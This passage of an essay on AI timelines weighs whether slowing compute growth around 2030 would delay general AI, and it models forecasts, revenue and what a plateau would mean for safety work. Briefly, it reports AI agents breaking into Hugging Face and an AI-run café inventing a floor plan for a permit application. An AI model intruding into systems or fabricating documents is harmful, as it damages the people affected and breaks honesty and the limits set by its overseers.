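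Anthropic's public and private accounts differed slightly as well. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

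Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report, as Mowshowitz notes. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to judge whether the same methods would work with less compute.

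All of this progress happened at a company whose compute was growing several-fold a year. To predict what AI help would achieve if compute grew more slowly, researchers would need to know how much its contribution depends on ever larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A developer could learn more by giving similar research teams the same AI tools but different amounts of compute, and comparing their discoveries.

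## What a plateau would mean for reaching general AI

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that general AI is most likely to arrive while the inputs to AI are growing fastest. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he would assign equal probability to each tenfold increase in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rather than to each calendar year. Developers are now achieving these increases quickly. Once a training run costs about a trillion dollars, spending may grow only a little faster than the economy, and each further tenfold increase will take much longer.

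The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2025) takes a similar view. It expects bottlenecks by 2030 or sooner, and thinks that if general AI has not arrived by then, progress could slow seriously and general AI could come much later. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the organisation's podcast, attributes the slowdown to chip supply. He argues in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that by 2030 developers will no longer be able to grow so fast by taking chips and memory away from phones and games.

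### A thousandfold increase

Suppose general AI needed 1,000 times as much compute as today's best models, with no change in algorithms. The wait would be

years = ln(1,000) / ln(yearly growth)

which gives 5.5 years if compute grows 3.55-fold a year, as in Nesov's trend for the largest training systems. At 1.56-fold, the rate he and a commenter expected after a slowdown, it would take 15.5 years. At 1.4-fold, with spending flat, it would take 20.5 years.

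Better algorithms shorten all these waits, but how much depends on whether algorithmic progress needs more compute. Under the rule that Whitfill and colleagues use, the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency grows 0.95 times as fast as the logarithm of compute. If compute follows Nesov's trend, algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.3-fold a year. The table compares that rule with the assumption that algorithms keep improving 3.3-fold a year regardless of chip supply.

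| Yearly compute growth | Compute alone | Algorithms keep their pace | Algorithms slow along with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55-fold | 5.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 1.56-fold | 15.5 years | 4.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 1.4-fold | 20.5 years | 4.5 years | 10.5 years |

If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, slower chip growth delays general AI by less than two years, so "much later" is wrong. If algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, the delay is five to eight years. A chip shortage alone is therefore not enough to estimate how far away general AI is, even if the thousandfold figure were known, which it isn't.

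### The yearly chance before and after a slowdown

We don't know how much effective compute general AI needs, so the argument is about probabilities. Suppose the necessary increase is between zero and ten orders of magnitude, with each order of magnitude equally likely to be the one that suffices. Suppose also that compute grows 3.55-fold a year until the end of 2029 and 1.56-fold a year afterwards, with algorithmic progress slowing too.

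Until 2029, effective compute grows slightly more than tenfold a year, which gives general AI about an 11% chance of arriving in any given year. After that, the annual chance drops below 4%. The chance of general AI by the end of 2029 is about a third, and the median date is autumn 2034. Without the slowdown, the median would be summer 2031. The most likely years are all before 2030, even though the median is well after it, as Aschenbrenner also points out.

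How much the yearly chance of reaching general AI drops depends on how sharply compute growth slows. If compute still doubled every year after 2029, the chance would be about 6% a year, a little over half the earlier figure. That is a smaller drop than "by 2030 or much later" suggests.

The calculation also assumes that enough effective compute will produce general AI, but the obstacle may be a missing idea. If there is a 50% chance of that, and the idea has a 3% chance of being found in any year regardless of chip supply, the yearly chance of reaching general AI falls from about 7% before the slowdown to just over 3% after it. The chance of reaching it by the end of 2029 is then only about 20%. If a missing idea were certainly the obstacle, the slowdown would not reduce the yearly chance.

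Ideas depend partly on compute, but someone who thinks general AI requires a conceptual breakthrough has much less reason to regard the years before 2030 as special.

### Decades, on economic grounds

Wiblin says some people in the field expect superintelligence in 2028, while others expect it in 15, 20 or 25 years. One argument for the later dates is that if AI could do all non-physical work, its revenue should be comparable to what people earn for that work, and it is currently far lower.

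If nearly half of America's $11 trillion in wages pays for non-physical work, and the world total is four times as large, wages for non-physical work worldwide come to about $20 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion in autumn 2026, which would have to double a little over seven times to match that. At one doubling a year, AI revenue would reach $20 trillion in early 2034. But fast-growing industries usually slow down as they get bigger, as internet companies did after 2000. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 30% longer than the one before, reaching $20 trillion would take about 19 years, until around 2045.

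This calculation is a useful check on dates read off a benchmark chart, but it has two weaknesses. First, sellers would not collect the whole wage bill. If they charged 30% of it, the target would be $6 trillion, and AI revenue would reach that in about 11 years, even with each doubling taking longer than the last. Second, revenue measures how much work customers have handed over, which could lag years behind what AI can do. The calculation is therefore better evidence about when AI will have taken over most office work than about when general AI will first exist.

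Another economic worry is that AI will become expensive as it takes on longer and messier work. Wiblin argued in January 2026 that AI was on course to cost more than the people it replaced. He withdrew this claim in July, after the AI safety group Redwood Research analysed METR's tasks and found that successful AI work had stayed at around 3% of the human cost even as the tasks got longer. This is a single analysis of mostly software tasks, so it doesn't settle whether AI would cost less than people at running a business.

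### New ideas instead of more compute

Some critics think current methods cannot produce general AI at any scale, so to them the growth rate of compute hardly matters. 80,000 Hours cites the AI researcher François Chollet as someone who considers the current approach fatally flawed. The forum essay *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* uses video as an example, arguing that AI models cannot learn from it in anything like the way they learn from text, even though researchers have worked on the problem for years and neither compute nor data is in short supply. It concludes that a bigger training run would not solve the problem.

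The best evidence for this camp comes from work with no clear right answer. Wiblin collected several experiments up to July 2026:

- In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation, an AI model gets $500 and a vending machine to run. Models finished with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier. The designers think a good human player would make over $60,000.
- Andon Labs, a company that tests AI on real businesses, put an AI system in charge of a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It also invented a floor plan for its outdoor-seating application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. The bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.
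- A shop in San Francisco under similar management went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.
- AA-Briefcase, a test built around a month of office work, had a best result of about 3% of tasks fully completed.

Wiblin points out that most new cafés fail under human owners too. He describes the trend as a move from catastrophic failure to mere failure. He would most like to know whether the gap between tidy and messy work is closing, but no existing test can measure this.

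The critics' recent record counts against them. In the autumn of 2025, many in the industry thought useful agents would need continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job) or another major design change. Useful coding agents arrived about two months later. As far as Wiblin could tell, developers had made no progress on any of the supposed obstacles and had just used more data and compute on better models. This doesn't show that learning from few examples or original insight will come the same way, but it does make "scaling cannot do this" a much riskier claim than it sounds.

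If the critics are right that general AI still depends on a discovery, the plateau argument matters much less. A chip shortage would then delay general AI mainly by leaving researchers with less money and fewer experiments.

### Automated research before the limits

People who expect general AI soon usually don't think chip supply has to keep growing as it has. They expect AI to take over AI research before the limits slow progress. Each improvement in AI software would then help produce the next, sustaining the progress that previously came from adding chips.

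AI may automate coding at about the same time that compute growth slows. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for what his group calls an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and compute growth is likely to slow between 2027 and 2030. But coding is only part of research. Wiblin thinks full automation of AI research is plausible in 2028, a date that would have surprised him six months earlier, but he also sees a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s. If the step from automated coding to automated research takes a couple of years, the limits on progress may take hold before AI research is automated.

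Arriving first may not be enough either. Wiblin suggests that if Anthropic replaced its whole staff with AI, its research might only double in speed, because experiments would still have to wait for chips. He thinks a tenfold or twentyfold gain is also possible. In the thousandfold example, the wait was eight years with compute growing 1.56-fold a year and algorithmic progress slowing along with it. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would cut the wait to 5.4 years. To get back to the original 2.8 years, AI would have to keep algorithms improving nearly five times as fast as they otherwise would.

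### What the forecasts measure

Published forecasts of general AI differ by decades, partly because they are about different events.

| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo), early 2026 | A leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | An AI system meets four conditions, including robotic skills | 2033 |
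| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that general AI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of specialists and of people with a strong forecasting record. Its demanding definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

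The figures in those rows assume that the panel will agree before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. If it does, the median expert's chance of agreement is 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall median is several years later than 2050.

The institute did not specify a path for compute in its question, so each panellist had to assume one. A slowdown alone cannot explain such late dates. In the illustration above, effective compute rises by seven factors of ten by the end of 2039. If that growth gave only a 20% chance of general AI, the possible compute requirements would have to be spread over 35 factors of ten, which is hard to believe. The panellists must think that something besides compute is missing, or expect algorithms to improve far more slowly than in the illustration.

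They may also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that specialists and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks. In the spring survey, the experts' median forecast for METR's longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a reading of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam gives a higher figure of four hours for the same model.

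In February, forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Those dates were two years later than they had been a year before. By late July, the median on Metaculus's own list of questions had moved slightly earlier, to October 2032. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises Metaculus's definition of general AI as too strict in one way and too loose in another. The definition requires robotic skills, which could delay the date, but not long independent work or new scientific insight, so a system might meet it and still be unable to do most office jobs. The Metaculus forecasters don't share a common assumption about compute either.

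Only the AI Futures Project builds compute into its method. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, then projects when a developer will have it. According to a reply to a reader on the project's blog, compute and human labour grow more slowly in later years, which stretches out the late end of the forecast. The project's uncertainty therefore already includes a plateau, and if 2028 passes without an Automated Coder, its dates should move later by more than the time elapsed.

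Forecasts of general AI can depend as much on how the question is worded as on views about chips. When a 2023 survey asked thousands of published AI researchers when AI would do every task better or more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2047. The same researchers gave only a 20% chance that every occupation would be automatable by 2079, although occupations are made up of tasks. The superforecasters who didn't expect the chance of general AI to reach 25% until 2048 made that forecast in 2022, along with predictions about training compute that have since proved wrong.

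The OECD scenarios that Bengio and colleagues use don't help to choose among these dates because they don't include probabilities. The forecasts that do include them allow for general AI arriving before any plateau or several decades after one.

### What continues during a plateau

If AI progress plateaued at the frontier, existing models would still get cheaper to run. Even if price-performance improved only 1.4-fold a year and nobody found a more efficient way to run a model, the cost of a given AI task would halve every two years and fall 29-fold in ten. An attempt at a freelance project that costs $150 today would then cost about $5.

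Customers could spend some of that saving on longer attempts. Wiblin notes that if AI work costs 3% as much as human work, a company could let a model reason for about 30 times as long before the two cost the same. The gain would come only once, and it might be modest because extra reasoning has diminishing returns, but it would still be worth having for valuable problems.

Adoption would also continue, and might matter more than anything else. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 70% chance, on average, that by 2040 AI will be at least as important to its century as electricity was to its own. They give about a 20% chance of general AI by 2039, so many of them expect an enormous economic effect without general AI.

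Researchers could keep improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, though more and more slowly. In the equation Whitfill and colleagues use, if the compute for experiments stops growing, efficiency after t years has multiplied by

(1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

where g is the starting growth rate and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Starting from 3.5-fold a year (g = 1.25), ten years of work would make algorithms about 14 times as efficient if β is 1, and about 90 times if β is 0.4. Uninterrupted progress at 3.5-fold would have made them more than 250,000 times as efficient. So a decade with a fixed stock of chips would yield roughly what developers currently get from algorithms in two to four years.

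These gains also make a restart possible. Suppose spending on chips stayed flat for five years while price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year, and then revenue from wider adoption persuaded investors to triple their budgets. They could then buy 16 times as much compute a year as before the plateau, and would have five years of unused research ideas to try on it. The yearly chance of reaching general AI could jump again after falling during the plateau.

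The AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s, when funding collapsed after AI fell short of expectations, are mainly useful for understanding how progress can restart. Neural networks revived around 2012, largely using methods developed decades earlier, once researchers had enough data and fast enough chips. A period without visible progress can therefore end quickly when new hardware makes an old idea practical. The winters are a poor guide to how deep a new slump would be, because AI had few paying customers then, whereas Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

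### Safety work and policy

A plateau would allow more time for safety work. Some research has to happen in sequence because each result suggests the next experiment, so extra staff can't speed it up much. Laws and international agreements are slow for similar reasons. Such work would help little if general AI arrives in 2028, but may be decisive if it arrives in 2045.

The extra time before general AI might be hard to use. People who had warned of general AI by 2030 would seem to have raised a false alarm, even if they had only called it likely. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares would have less to give, and legislators would turn to other issues. 80,000 Hours argues that people should work on the risks even if general AI is a few decades away, because the problems might take a lot of work and the stakes are very high. It quotes the AI policy researcher Helen Toner: "even the skeptical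 view implies we're in for a wild decade or two."

Existing models would remain dangerous during a plateau. OpenAI's agents were already capable enough to break into Hugging Face in 2026. A plateau would also give open-weight models time to catch up, so policy that relies on supervising a handful of companies would become less useful, and it would become more useful to defend software, banks and laboratories against widely available AI.

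Slower growth could make agreements between rivals easier to keep. A developer that secretly carries on for a year while others pause would gain a fourfold lead in compute at the recent pace of growth, but only a 1.56-fold lead after a slowdown. However, the argument for a deliberate pause is most pressing before a plateau. Wiblin, who declined to sign a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, wrote in July 2026 that the benefits of slowing down were close to outweighing the drawbacks. He added that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have all said they want a coordinated pause to be possible.

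### Planning for a plateau and being wrong

Nobody has to be sure about the plateau to decide how much to prepare for its absence. Let p be the chance of a plateau before general AI, C the cost of preparations that turn out to be premature, and L the extra harm from being unprepared if general AI arrives early. Preparing is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × L > p × C

If the chance of a plateau is 80%, preparing now is worthwhile whenever being unprepared would do more than four times as much harm as preparing too soon. At 95%, the threshold rises to 19 times. Given what people fear from badly controlled general AI, even someone confident of a plateau should probably pay for cheap precautions, such as outside evaluation of unreleased models and a tested procedure for halting a training run. Many of these would also be useful during a plateau, which reduces the harm of preparing too soon.

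The same inequality is a reason to avoid the most drastic measures when the chance of a plateau is high. A government that reorganised its schools or welfare system to prepare for general AI in 2029 could do lasting damage if the technology didn't arrive until 2050. Individuals face a similar risk, for instance if they abandon a long training because they expect AI to make it pointless.

Waiting for clear evidence of a plateau is risky because that evidence might come only two or three years after compute growth had slowed. In Wiblin's slow case, general AI arrives in 2036, and he thinks even those ten years are very little time for societies to adapt.
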